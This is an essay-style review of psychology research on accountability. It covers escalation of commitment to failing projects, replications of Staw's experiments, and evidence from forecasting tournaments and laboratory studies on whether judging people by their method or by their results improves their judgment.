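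Tetlock and Mellers cite a 1986 study by Curley, Yates and Abrams as evidence that accountability makes people avoid ambiguity (unknown odds) rather indiscriminately. They also cite 1994 work by Tetlock and Boettger in which accountability made people avoid risk (known odds but an uncertain result). Avoiding unknown odds is sensible when somebody else knows more than you do, such as the seller of a used car, but it leads to worse decisions when people do it whatever the reason for the uncertainty.

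If the second bag paid $120 instead of $100, it would be worth $60 on average, compared with $50 for the first bag. An employee who chose the first bag to avoid an awkward question would cost her employer only $10 on average. If a hundred employees each made the same choice with a different pair of bags, each could justify it to the auditor, but the employer would lose $1,000 on average.

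## Defending a position already taken

In the 1989 experiment, volunteers who had taken a position and expected to defend it thought in simpler ways, but they had committed themselves only by making a few marks on a scale, and they received no bad news afterward. In studies of escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more into a failing course of action, people learn that their choice has turned out badly and must decide whether to keep going, usually with money at stake.

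### How one bad decision leads to another

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) described a cycle in which the need to justify an earlier decision leads to more spending, which can lead to further losses. Suppose the head of a city's transport department announces a bicycle-hire scheme and promises that it will pay for itself. A year later hardly anyone is using it, and the newspapers ask whether she made a mistake. She wants to look competent and true to her word, so she looks for reasons why the scheme was right, such as that the summer was wet and the docking stations are too far apart. She then asks for money to build more stations. If those fail too, she has a larger mistake to explain.

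An official who keeps funding a failing city scheme may be trying to justify the spending to the newspapers or to herself. Brockner (1992) explained that people get trapped because they won't admit, to themselves or to others, that they spent the earlier money in vain. A promise not to blame her might free her to close the scheme if she is worried about the newspapers. It won't help much if she can't bear to think of herself as someone who wastes public money, and the city may then need somebody else to make the decision.

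### Staw's experiment and its replications

Staw asked 240 students to make decisions for a fictitious company. Some chose which of its two divisions would receive $10 million, while others learned that another financial officer had already chosen. They all then saw how the divisions had performed over the next five years and divided another $20 million between them. According to Bazerman (1984), when the chosen division had done badly, students who had chosen it themselves gave it significantly more money than students who had inherited the choice. When it had done well, it made no difference who had chosen it. This pattern suggested that students gave more money to justify their earlier choice, since they had a reason to justify it only when it had failed.

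Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, repeated the experiment with 400 online volunteers and nearly identical materials. The table shows the average amount, in millions of dollars, that volunteers gave to the division that had received the first investment.

| Results so far | Volunteer made the first choice | Someone else made it |
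|---|---|---|
| Good | 11.49 | 9.02 |
| Bad | 8.41 | 6.99 |

Volunteers gave more to a division they had chosen themselves than volunteers who had not made the choice did, by about 0.4 standard deviations overall. Self-justification predicts a larger gap after bad results, but there was no sign of one. The gap was $1.42 million after bad results and $2.47 million after good ones, and the difference between these was well within chance. Even the volunteers who had chosen the failing division gave it less than half of the new money, though the other volunteers gave it even less.

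Another attempt, *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021), found no escalation among 365 people, who invested more in the more promising projects. McCain (1986) had already pointed to several early studies that seemed to contradict the self-justification explanation.

A simpler explanation is that people who choose a division tend to think it is the better one, while many of those who take over someone else's choice would have preferred the other. Those who made the choice would then invest more in it whether the results were good or bad, which is roughly what Dhanda and colleagues found. People who kept funding a project for this reason might be too optimistic, but they wouldn't be covering up a mistake.

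### Escalation without an audience

Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer (2023), in *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions*, tried to separate responsibility from preference using a simplified poker game with real money. In their second experiment, 49 volunteers began each round with 150 points. Investing 50 of them revealed another card. Players could then quit and keep the remaining 100, or invest those too and finish with 300 points if they won and none if they lost. Ignoring ties, investing again is worth more than quitting when the chance of winning is above one third, because a one-third chance of 300 points is worth 100.

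In some rounds the players made the first investment themselves. In others, a computer adviser made it, either at random or only when the odds were good. Before the game, the players had said whether they would invest in each hand, so the researchers could account for their preferences.

Players were more likely to invest again if they had made the first investment themselves than if the good adviser had made it, when the odds and their stated preference were the same. The result was the same in a third experiment, run online with 80 people. Nobody asked the players to justify anything, so a wish to look consistent to others can't easily explain the result. Private commitment alone had no clear effect in 1989, but no money depended on it then.

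Preference may still explain part of this. The players could only answer yes or no about each hand, so a hand they loved counted the same as one they barely liked. Doerflinger and colleagues also describe earlier research in which preferences explained the whole effect of responsibility, although a later meta-analysis found the effect of preferences too small to do so.

### When the audience is sceptical

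The best-known evidence that an audience makes escalation worse is a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw. Tahmisoglu and Ganzetti describe it in *The Escalation of Commitment to a Course of Action*, a summary of a later review by Staw. Business students played administrators whose policy was producing bad results. Their jobs were either secure or insecure, and they had met either strong or little resistance to the policy. Those with insecure jobs who had met strong resistance put the most resources into the failing policy. According to Tetlock and colleagues, the resistance came from a sceptical board of directors, and being accountable made it harder for people to write off money they had already spent.

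All the administrators had a failing policy to justify to themselves, so the extra spending probably came from pressure from other people. But the administrators who spent more may have been trying to keep their jobs rather than defend their past decisions. An administrator who expects to lose her job unless the policy recovers has little to lose by spending more of the organisation's money on it. Doing so could be sensible for her even if it is bad for the organisation and she judges the policy's chances accurately.

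Audiences may also reward persistence. Tahmisoglu and Ganzetti describe another study in which people rated administrators most highly when they had stuck to one policy that eventually succeeded. *Staying the course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) reports three preregistered experiments with 3,888 people, which found that people trust decision makers who escalate their commitment, and that those decision makers are in fact more trustworthy. The trust is therefore reasonable, since someone who sticks with a failing project may also keep promises. But a manager who knows that persistence earns trust has a reason to continue even when she privately expects the project to fail.

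### Attempts to reduce escalation

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several ways of making people more responsive to evidence about a losing project. Making bad results less threatening was one of the most effective. People also escalated less when they were accountable for how they made the decision, but not when they were accountable for its result. Someone judged on her method can abandon a failing project and still be judged well. If she is judged only on the result, admitting failure now guarantees a bad judgment, whereas continuing leaves some chance of a good one.

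The evidence for this advice is weak. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study and records it as a failure. In that attempt, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021) followed the original materials and procedure as closely as they could and found no effect of either kind of accountability. They then ran a second experiment with a stronger form of accountability and again found no effect. These results also weaken the case for one of the conditions on Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 list, that the audience should care about how people reach their judgments.

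*Process Accountability, Information Search, Time* argues that accountability for the process makes people search for information more evenly, and that this reduces escalation mainly at later stages of a project. A short experiment could therefore miss the effect. But timing can't easily explain why the failed replication differed from the experiment that originally found the effect, because the replication copied it closely.

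McNamara (2002) mentions two other possible remedies. In an experiment by Kirby and Davis, closer monitoring reduced escalation. Staw and two colleagues concluded from bank data that banks became less committed to failing courses of action after their top managers left. A new manager's reputation and self-image aren't tied to the old decisions. The bank data come from real professionals, but a bank that replaces its managers may also be changing its policies for other reasons.

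The monitoring result seems to conflict with Fox and Staw's experiment, in which people facing a hostile board escalated more. Perhaps the effect of being watched depends on what the watchers will do with what they see. A monitor who spots trouble early gives a manager a reason to stop while the loss is small, but a board that opposed the policy from the start gives her a reason to try to prove the board wrong.

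People can also prepare for the decision themselves, by planning to stop and deliberate at a particular point. In three experiments, Doerflinger (2017) found that people who had done this were less likely to stick to a failing course of action. One experiment used a standard investment problem and the other two a task similar to poker. Such a plan doesn't depend on an audience, so it might work even when people are deceiving only themselves.

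### A weak result after two years

Suppose a team has spent two years developing a blood test for a kidney disease. The test will be useful if it detects 80% of cases. In the first trial, with 20 patients, it detects only 13, or 65%.

One funder asks the team to explain why it chose this test two years ago and what it has done with the money since. The team might answer that 20 patients is a very small sample, that one hospital stored its samples badly, and that the approach is sound but needs another year. Tetlock and Mellers describe forecasters who defend bad predictions in much the same way, saying they were basically right and "just off on timing". All of this could be true, but the funder's question leads the team to collect arguments for its original choice, and the team has no reason to mention that a rival group's urine test looks cheaper.

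The excuse about the hospital could be especially persuasive. In one study that Tahmisoglu and Ganzetti summarise, people cut their commitment when the prospects were bleak, but kept investing large amounts when they could blame an outside cause and had some hope of recovering their losses. That can be reasonable, because an outside cause may not recur. It also makes an outside cause a very useful excuse for a team that wants to continue.

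Another funder says that it won't reopen the original decision and asks how the team will decide what to do next. The team might now say that it has lowered its estimate of the test's chance of working from 70% to 43%, and that finishing the work would cost £250,000. It might add that it can cheaply test another 20 patients first, and will stop if the test detects 13 or fewer of them. The team can take the weak result seriously without conceding that it was wrong to begin.

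A team determined to continue could still answer the second funder's question dishonestly, by exaggerating its chances or by promising to stop only after a result so bad that it is almost certain never to happen. The funder would have to know enough about blood tests to notice. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues also found no benefit from accountability for the process, so changing the question may not be enough.

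### When it makes sense to continue

The team's figures show why a sensible team might continue after a bad result. Suppose a working test detects 80% of cases and a failed one detects 60%. Detecting 13 out of 20 is about three times as likely with a failed test, so the chance that the test works falls from 70% to 43%. If a working test is worth £1 million and a failed one is worth nothing, finishing the work is worth £430,000 on average and costs £250,000, so the team should carry on.

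If the second trial also detects 13 out of 20, the chance falls to 20%. Finishing is then worth about £200,000 on average, which is less than it costs, so the team should stop. Neither calculation includes the money the team spent in the first two years.

Past spending can still matter indirectly, because it may have brought the project close to completion. Northcraft (1986) pointed out that when a project has large setup costs, a small amount spent near the end often brings a large return, even if the project never earns back its total cost. If a city has spent £90 million on a bridge that will be worth £30 million, and needs only £10 million more to finish it, finishing reduces the total loss from £90 million to £70 million. Staw (1981) gave the example of someone who has spent three years on an advanced degree in a field with few jobs. She might reasonably decide to finish, depending on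 how much longer it will take and what the degree will be worth to her.

People also make the opposite mistake of quitting too early. The poker players often quit when they should have invested, even when their chance of losing was very low. Making the first investment themselves made them less likely to do this, so the sense of responsibility that lowered their scores on bad hands helped them on good ones. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester (2026) studied both mistakes in two experiments with innovation managers. They found that sticking with a failing project and dropping a promising one had different effects on how much managers escalated in their next project. If an organisation punishes only one of these mistakes, its people may make the other more often.

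Projects can also overrun without anyone being irrational. *The Dynamics of Escalation Phenomenon* (Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues, 1988) describes a simulation in which spending continued after it stopped being worthwhile, although the model contained no decision errors. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, a sceptical essay, argues that many supposed examples of the sunk cost fallacy are not mistakes. So a team that kept going, or whose project eventually failed, was not necessarily bolstering.

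### Telling the two apart

The most useful evidence is what the team does when it gets a result it had said would make it stop. If the second trial detects 12 patients and the team stops, it had probably continued because it thought the test might work. If it instead decides that 20 patients were too few, it is probably bolstering, since it knew there would be 20 when it promised to stop.

Sometimes a team has a good reason to change its mind, such as discovering that a freezer broke down. The funder can then ask whether the team would have reported the breakdown if the test had detected 18 patients. Having someone check the freezers before anyone sees the results is better still.

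A funder could also use Staw's comparison and show the evidence to people who know the field but did not start the project. If they would also continue, the team's decision is probably reasonable. If they wouldn't, the team may be bolstering, but it may also know things the outsiders weren't shown, or may always have been more optimistic than they were.

To deal with that last possibility, the funder could ask everyone for an estimate before the trial, much as Doerflinger and colleagues asked their players about each hand before the game, and then check how far each estimate moves. Using the figures above, an outsider who gave the test a 50% chance should drop to about 25% after the first trial, and a team that began at 70% should drop to about 43%. The team can reasonably remain more hopeful than the outsider. But if its estimate only falls to 65%, and it can't point to anything the outsider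 doesn't know, it is giving the bad result too little weight.

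## Answering for the method or for the result

Most psychologists in the field would have expected Simonson and Staw's finding that people escalated less if they answered for their method. In their 2014 chapter, Patil and colleagues listed other experiments in which process accountability made people search for information more thoroughly and pay closer attention to it. Psychologists usually gave two reasons for these effects. Someone judged on her method can worry less about bad luck, because she is safe as long as she works sensibly. Questions about her method also direct her attention to how she is deciding, while an order to get the right answer gives her no guidance. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter.

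### The case for judging the method

Psychologists often cite the 1996 experiments by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates in support of process accountability. As Potter (1998) describes in *Effects of process vs. outcome accountability, responsibility, and identifiability on solution quality*, volunteers read background facts about a person and estimated the probability that he or she held a particular attitude. Only some of the facts helped predict the attitude, and the researchers could check the estimates against the true answers. The researchers told one group to expect an interview about how and why they had used the facts. They told another group that everyone would learn how accurate their estimates were and that the five most accurate people would win a prize. They promised a third group anonymity.

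The volunteers who answered for their method were better calibrated. But *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017) reports that they also made more use of irrelevant facts. This resembles the dilution effect, and it matters because good judgment requires discrimination as well as calibration. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

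Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla forecast the same ten events, and five of them happen. Ann says 50% every time. She is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can learn from her which events to expect. Ben says 80% for five events, four of which happen, and 20% for the other five, one of which happens. He is well calibrated and discriminates. Carla sorts the events as Ben does, but she says 95% and 5%. She discriminates as well as he does but is overconfident.

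An interview about her method might lead Carla to say 80% instead of 95%. Her calibration would improve, although she would know no more about which events to expect. If she also started to take irrelevant facts seriously, she might get worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Better calibration therefore doesn't show that process accountability improves judgment in general.

Another problem is that a prize for the top five gives people a reason to be overconfident, which an ordinary manager who checks results might not do. Suppose a volunteer thinks there is a 70% chance that someone holds an attitude. She will score best on average by saying 70%. But if she says 100%, she will be exactly right seven times out of ten, which gives her a better chance of the very high score she needs to win a prize.

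Patil and colleagues had two broader objections to the laboratory evidence. First, the volunteers who answered for their method usually expected an interview, which suggests that the experimenters valued their opinions, while those who answered for results often met nobody and competed for a bonus. Second, the experimenters rarely told people what they considered a good method. These volunteers were in much the same position as those in the 1989 experiment who didn't know their partner's politics and responded with pre-emptive self-criticism. Employees usually know which procedures their managers approve of, and can satisfy the managers by following those procedures, whether or not the procedures work.

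Process accountability does not always help in the laboratory either. In the first of two experiments by Hoffmann and colleagues, 144 volunteers learned to estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were from features such as the length of their legs. One group had to explain 20 of their 250 practice judgments well enough for someone else to reproduce them. This group became no more or less accurate than the others, though they were less confident in the judgments they had to explain. The second experiment, with 110 people and a simpler relationship between the features and the answer, also found no effect on accuracy.

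Potter found that process accountability did harm. Students suggested solutions to a parking problem and picked one as the best. Those who had to justify how they had come up with their solutions picked worse ones than those who had to justify the solutions themselves or had nothing to justify. But the experiment confirmed none of Potter's predictions. This result was unexpected and comes from a master's thesis, so it needs a replication before anyone relies on it.

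### The forecasting tournament

Most of these experiments lasted a single session, so people who answered for their results had little chance to learn from them. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports a ten-month experiment within a forecasting competition sponsored by IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence services. Between August 2014 and June 2015, forecasters could give probabilities for up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. They explained their forecasts in writing and could change them until the answer was known.

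For the main comparison, the researchers randomly assigned 1,850 people to process, outcome or hybrid accountability. Nearly all had a university degree, and 39% had competed the year before. About two thirds worked in teams and the rest alone, and accountability had similar effects on both groups.

Everyone in this comparison took a 90-minute online course in forecasting. It taught them, among other things, to start from how often similar events had happened in the past, to revise their forecasts as time passed, and to review their mistakes. They then learned how the researchers would judge them:

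- **Outcome accountability:** only accuracy counted. Forecasters received an accuracy score whenever one of their questions closed, about three times a month, and could see how they ranked.
- **Process accountability:** only the quality of the forecaster's method counted. Forecasters received a monthly score from 0 to 100, along with examples of good explanations.
- **Hybrid accountability:** accuracy and method counted equally, and forecasters received both scores.

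Half of the process score came from activities that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as revising forecasts often and including links in explanations. Forecasters knew roughly how this half worked, but not which activities counted. The other half came from trained forecasters outside the experiment, about eleven of whom rated each explanation for usefulness and how well it applied the course. Forecasters in the process group could see how their questions had turned out, but didn't receive their accuracy scores until the season ended.

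### Scoring a forecast

Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). To calculate it, you take the difference between the forecast and what happened for each possible answer (1 for the answer that came true and 0 for any other), then square the differences and add them up. If a forecaster gives a missile test a 75% chance and it happens, she scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. If it doesn't happen, she scores 1.125.

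The score reflects both calibration and discrimination. In the example with ten events, Ann would average 0.50, Ben 0.32 and Carla 0.365. Carla scores 0.045 worse than Ben because she is overconfident, and Ann scores 0.18 worse than Ben because she can't tell the events apart.

The Brier score, on which lower is better, also rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes an event has a 75% chance can expect to average 0.375 if she reports 75%, but 0.50 if she rounds it up to 100%. She is in a similar position to the expert in the reputation model whose audience later learns the truth.

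### Accuracy by group

The researchers averaged the forecasts within each group and scored these averages on 135 questions. The table also shows how often forecasters outside the experiment changed their own forecasts after reading an explanation from each group.

| Accountability | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Readings that led to a changed forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |
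| Hybrid | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

The outcome group was the most accurate and the process group the least. The difference between them was statistically significant but modest. It was roughly the difference between giving the true answer to a two-answer question a 63% chance, which scores about 0.277, and giving it 59%, which scores about 0.330. The gap between individual forecasters in the two groups was smaller, at 0.018 points. It was barely significant, and lost significance when the researchers measured errors without squaring them. The hybrid group's individual forecasters were about as accurate as the outcome group's.

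Individuals in the outcome and process groups were about equally accurate on the season's early questions, but the outcome group did better on the later ones. This change was statistically significant with both measures of error. Chang and colleagues had thought that process accountability might help at first, because people could rely on the course while they gained experience, but no early advantage appeared. The outcome group's growing lead suggests that its members were learning from their results, which they could hardly have done in a single session.

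More people in the outcome group also stayed to the end, about 85% compared with 80% in the process group. The real advantage of outcome accountability is larger than the measured one if the process group mainly lost its less committed members, but smaller if good forecasters left because they disliked having their methods graded.

In a separate comparison on another platform, forecasters who answered for their results had a much better Brier score (0.282) than a control group that answered for nothing (0.411). Accountability may not explain all of the difference, because the control group also received no training or feedback, and the paper gives conflicting accounts of whether the researchers assigned people to it at random.

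Chang and colleagues argued that training could not explain the difference, because trained and untrained forecasters who answered for their results in the main competition had similar scores (0.277 and 0.269). Feedback could still explain it, since people who saw their scores privately several times a month might have improved as much without answering to anyone.

Members of the process group were judged partly on how well they applied the course. If untrained people did just as well, the group may have been following a method that didn't help much. The course may still have been useful, because the same kind of training had improved accuracy in earlier years, and averaging many forecasts can hide improvements in individual ones. But the experiment is a weaker test of process accountability than it would have been if the course had clearly worked that year.

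### Why the process group fell behind

In all three groups, forecasters who reported using the course's methods more often were more accurate. The process group had the strongest reason to use them, yet it was the least accurate. This may be because good forecasters tend to use these methods but owe only part of their accuracy to them. For example, someone who follows the news closely will probably put many links in her explanations, but a less interested forecaster who adds links to impress her raters won't necessarily understand the news any better.

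Chang and colleagues suggested another explanation, that people who have to show they are following good practice become self-conscious about it and experiment less. They cite a flight-simulator study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in which outcome accountability made pilots better at improvising when conditions changed. The forecasting results fit this explanation, but Chang and colleagues did not measure experimentation directly.

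Feedback may again be a simpler explanation. The outcome group received frequent scores that showed exactly how bad each mistake had been. The process group had to work this out from the answers to the questions, and its monthly scores measured something else. Chang and colleagues acknowledged that more detailed feedback on each part of the method might have helped the process group, and that they tested only one version of each kind of accountability. Another experiment could give everyone the same feedback on accuracy and vary only what they have to answer for.

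### Explanations that helped other people

The process group did better at helping others. Forecasters outside the experiment read both groups' explanations without seeing the probabilities that went with them. Reading an explanation from the process group led them to change a forecast 10.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the outcome group. The changes improved accuracy by about the same amount on average for both groups, and 85% of all changes were in the right direction.

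If that 85% held for each group, a thousand readings of the process group's explanations would have led to about 90 improved forecasts, compared with about 70 for the outcome group. The process group's explanations persuaded more readers, but those readers gained no more than the ones the outcome group persuaded. There is no sign that the process group learned to persuade people of things that weren't true, which would have been worrying.

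This is partly expected, since half of the process score depended on whether other forecasters found the explanations useful. Forecasters in the outcome group gained nothing by explaining themselves well. A forecaster might know from experience that governments usually miss their own deadlines, and use this to make good forecasts without writing it down. To get a good process score, she would have to write it down, and other people could then use it.

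Hybrid accountability kept much of both benefits. In the table, the hybrid group had about 60% of the outcome group's advantage in accuracy over the process group, and about 70% of the process group's advantage in persuading readers. These forecasters seem to have managed both goals reasonably well, although some psychologists had feared that people with two goals would concentrate on one and neglect the other. An organisation whose members learn from one another might accept slightly less accuracy from individuals in return for better explanations.

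### Following rules too closely or too loosely

People who have a rule can err by sticking to it when it no longer works, or by abandoning it when nothing would work better. Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, tested for both mistakes with a task in which people learn to predict something from several imperfect clues. Process accountability led people to follow the rules too closely, while outcome accountability led them to stray too far from them.

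Suppose a rule for predicting whether a shop will sell out of bread is right 70% of the time, and its errors are unpredictable. A manager who follows it for 100 days will be right on about 70 of them. If she instead predicts the opposite on 30 of those days, based on hunches that carry no information, she will be right on about 58: 49 of the 70 days when she follows the rule and 9 of the 30 when she doesn't. A manager who answers for results is more likely to make this mistake than one who answers for her method, because each wrong prediction looks like something she should have avoided.

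Now suppose a rival bakery closes, and the rule is then right only 40% of the time. The manager would do better to do the opposite of what it says, which would be right 60% of the time. But if she answers only for whether she followed the rule, she has little reason to notice that it has stopped working.

Patil and colleagues had described similar behaviour in a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen. People who answered for the accuracy of their judgments were less willing to use a rule the experimenters gave them, and looked for something better. This is a good idea only if there is something better to find.

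Two further studies by Patil, Tetlock and Mellers found that group norms could reduce both problems. "Self-focused" norms, which presumably encourage people to go their own way, made process accountability less likely to produce excessive conformity. "Other-focused" norms made outcome accountability less likely to produce excessive deviation. So an organisation might benefit from encouraging independence if it judges people on procedure, or attention to colleagues if it judges them on results.

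### Nine experiments together

If process accountability suits stable tasks and outcome accountability suits changing ones, a review of the experiments should find that the better kind depends on the task. *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (Sharon et al., 2022) combined nine experiments from seven published studies and found almost no overall difference between the two. The average difference was −0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.21 to 0.03), where a negative number favours outcome accountability.

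They then divided the experiments by task complexity. In the six with complex tasks, outcome accountability did better by 0.48 standard deviations. In the three with simple tasks, process accountability did better by 0.96 standard deviations. This agrees with *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011), which found that process accountability had an advantage only in relatively simple judgments.

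The pattern is plausible, but nine experiments are too few to establish it. Their results also varied widely, and chance could explain only about 4% of the variation. Something besides task complexity must have affected the results a great deal, because the experiments disagreed even within each group. Chance explained only 8% of the variation among the complex tasks and 16% among the simple ones. An average of such different results is a poor guide to what would happen in any particular workplace.

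The classification of the tasks is also open to question. Two doctoral candidates in nursing rated each task on the number of actions involved, how far these had to be coordinated, and how much conditions changed. Their ratings agreed closely, but they gave the lowest possible complexity score to a task in which people invented ideas for a new product. Many people would consider that harder to do well than the tasks usually called simple. The simple group contained only three experiments, so moving one could change the result considerably.

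The published table also contains errors. For the second session of a business simulation by Davis and colleagues (2007), it gives group sizes of 207 and 215, the same sizes it gives for the forecasting tournament. The first session of that simulation had groups of 44 and 46. The table lists another experiment with 80 people in one group and none in the other. Its rows add up to 1,362 people, but the article reports 1,080.

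The error in the second session's sample size may not have affected the calculations. The complex tasks would involve 1,130 people if the printed figures were right, but 798 if that session had 90 people. Their confidence interval, from −0.62 to −0.33, is about as wide as one would expect from 750 people, so the researchers probably used 90 in the calculations and copied the wrong number into the table. It is still worth checking the result against the original paper by Davis and colleagues before relying on it.

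Even with the smaller number, more than half of the people in the complex group come from the forecasting tournament, so the review is not independent support for the tournament's result. The review also leaves out Siegel-Jacobs and Yates's paper, because it lacked the necessary figures and Sharon and colleagues could not obtain them.

### What each form needs

People who answer for a single result may not know how to get a good one. *How to improve project funding decisions* (van Rinsum, 2020) describes an experiment in which 83 students played managers of a clothing company. The company had tried longer opening hours for a year, and the students had to decide from its figures how much to invest next, up to €100,000. The best amount was €52,000. About 33% of the students who had to answer for their reasoning found it, compared with 5% of those who had to answer for the result.

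But some of the students who answered for the result also received a diagram of how the company's activities affected one another, from on-time deliveries through customer satisfaction to income, and about 30% of them found the best amount. Each of these groups had only about twenty students, so 5% is one student, 30% is about six, and the figures are imprecise. The figures suggest that the students who answered for the result lacked a method rather than motivation. Unlike the forecasters, these students had only one attempt, so they couldn't learn a method from their mistakes.

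Outcome accountability therefore needs results that arrive often enough for people to learn from them. Suppose one way of choosing investments succeeds 70% of the time and another 60%. After one investment with each, the better method is ahead 28% of the time, the worse method is ahead 18% of the time, and otherwise they are tied. After a hundred investments with each, the better method is ahead about 92% of the time. The forecasters could answer more than a hundred questions in ten months, and Chang and colleagues left open whether their findings would hold for people with fewer chances to learn.

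The results also have to arrive while people can still change what they do. A manager whose projects take ten years to succeed or fail might see three or four results in her career. If her employer rewards her for those results, it will mostly reward luck, and she won't learn much from them. She might also keep a failing project going, like the administrators in the escalation experiments.

Process accountability avoids this problem, but it needs a method that works and an audience that can tell when someone is using it properly. Finding out whether a method works usually requires collecting results. The tournament's researchers had three years of forecasts to draw on when they designed the process score, and the people they judged by it still did worse than those they judged on accuracy. An employer with no such record can only reward what it believes is good practice, and employees can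 conform to that belief as easily as to any other.

When the final result is far away, people can still answer for predictions about earlier events. A forester who plants a hillside won't know for forty years whether she chose the right trees, but she can predict how many seedlings will survive their first winter, explain why, and let her employer count them in the spring. The count would test her understanding of frost and soil. It would be a much weaker test of her forecast of the price of oak in forty years, and she could become very good at keeping seedlings alive while planting the wrong trees.

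## Judgments that are hard to put into words

A forester may find it hard to explain why a group of trees looks unhealthy to her if she is comparing it with hundreds of woods she has walked through. If her employer asks her to justify that judgment, she might find a rule that fits it, or she might switch to a different judgment that she knows how to defend. Most experiments on accountability can't show which is more likely, because they gave people the relevant facts on a page and required no experience.

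### Adding up features and remembering cases

Suppose two people predict how well a new phone will sell. One has worked out that a long battery life helps sales and awkward software hurts them, so she adds up the phone's good and bad points. The other remembers a similar phone from a few months ago and expects the new one to do about as well. Psychologists call the first method cue abstraction, where a cue is any feature that helps to predict the result, and the second exemplar memory, where an exemplar is a remembered case. The second person may be just as accurate, but she will have less to say if asked for her reasons.

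De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga studied both methods in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, which is also a chapter of de Langhe's 2011 dissertation, *Contingencies*. In their first study, students predicted the popularity of phones for elderly people on a scale from 0 to 8. The eight phones were red or blue, tall or wide, and had four or five buttons. Students saw each phone 15 times and learned its popularity after every prediction.

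For some students this was an elemental task, in which each feature adds a fixed amount to a phone's popularity. A phone might start with 1 point and gain 3 for being red, 2 for being wide and 1 for having a fifth button. For the others it was a configural task, in which the effect of each feature depends on the other features. The table shows the popularity of the four phones with four buttons, before the researchers added random variation.

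| Phone | Elemental task | Configural task |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and tall | 1 | 1.0 |
| Blue and wide | 3 | 6.3 |
| Red and tall | 4 | 7.0 |
| Red and wide | 6 | 4.3 |

In the elemental task, being wide always adds 2 points. In the configural task, it adds 5.3 points to the blue phone and takes 2.7 from the red one. Averaged over all eight phones in the configural task, width makes no difference, and neither does colour or the number of buttons. A student who tries to work out what each feature is worth therefore can't do better in that task than guessing the average, about 4.7, every time. A student can do well in either task by remembering individual phones, for example that the red, wide one scored about 4 last time.

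### Who predicted better

Some students learned before they started that they would have to justify their strategy in an interview, and that only the quality of this justification would count. Others learned that only their accuracy would count. The experiment had no group without accountability.

Among the 131 students in the first study, those who answered for their method made smaller errors in the elemental task than those who answered for their results. In the configural task, the two groups did not differ detectably. A second study, with 87 students and a 10-point scale, gave the same pattern. In the elemental task, the root mean square error, which counts large misses more heavily than small ones, was 2.46 for students who answered for their method and 2.73 for those who answered for their results. The effect of accountability differed significantly between the two tasks in both studies,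 though the difference was barely significant in the second.

De Langhe and his colleagues argued that people who expect to explain their method look harder for rules, and that this helps only when there are simple rules to find. In the first study, students who expected to explain their method reported working more systematically in both tasks, but more systematic students made better predictions only in the elemental one. In the second study, students solved six pattern puzzles that test how well people work out rules. Expecting to explain their method improved the elemental predictions of students who did badly on the puzzles, but not of those who did well, who had probably been looking for rules anyway.

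The third study, with 86 students, tested this explanation more directly. It used only an elemental task, with four features, and students who answered for their method again did better (a typical error of 1.38 against 1.71). The researchers fitted two mathematical models to each student's predictions, one that adds up features and one that compares each phone with remembered ones. They checked how well each model predicted the student's judgments of phones she had not seen before. The adding-up model fitted better when students answered for their method, but only among those who described themselves as less inclined to think analytically. The memory model fitted about equally well under both kinds of accountability.

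There is some direct evidence that process accountability encourages people to use rules. The evidence that it does not affect memory for cases is weaker, because the researchers did not fit their models to the configural task, where memory matters most.

The students also seem to have learned very little in the configural task. In the first study, always guessing the average would have given a typical error of about 2.3, even without the random variation, and the students' errors averaged 2.35. In the second study, the corresponding figures were 3.43 and 3.41. The students' predictions improved between the first round and the last, but over the whole task they did about as well as someone who never looked at the phones. Most of them had not acquired an intuitive skill, so accountability could hardly have damaged one.

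ERIM, de Langhe's research institute, concluded in a news item about the dissertation, *Contingencies*, that companies are justified in judging managers by results, because most business problems are complex and nonlinear. This goes beyond the evidence, since students who answered for their results did no better or worse than the others in the configural task.

### Two further tests

*Hour of Judgment*, a later dissertation by Sluga at the same university, repeated the elemental task from the third study with students from the same pool. De Langhe reviewed the materials. Students who were held accountable for their method again made smaller errors, but the difference was about half as large as before, and the true effect could be zero. They also knew somewhat better how the features affected popularity, as one would expect if they had been looking for rules.

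Sluga added a version in which two of the four features had no effect on popularity, and found no sign that these useless features changed the effect of accountability. Process accountability might have done harm here, since students in the dilution experiments who expected to explain themselves gave too much weight to irrelevant facts. But Sluga's students saw the right answer after most of their predictions, so they could learn that a feature didn't matter. The students in the dilution experiments were never told how Robert's grades turned out.

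Hoffmann and colleagues expected that having to explain a judgment would make people's judgments worse in a task they solve from memory. They tested this in their experiments with poisonous bugs and found no effect on accuracy. In the first experiment, some of the bugs' features multiplied one another's effects, so people could do well by remembering similar bugs. A working-paper version by Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), *Justifying the judgment process affects confidence but neither accuracy, nor strategy use*, gives the details.

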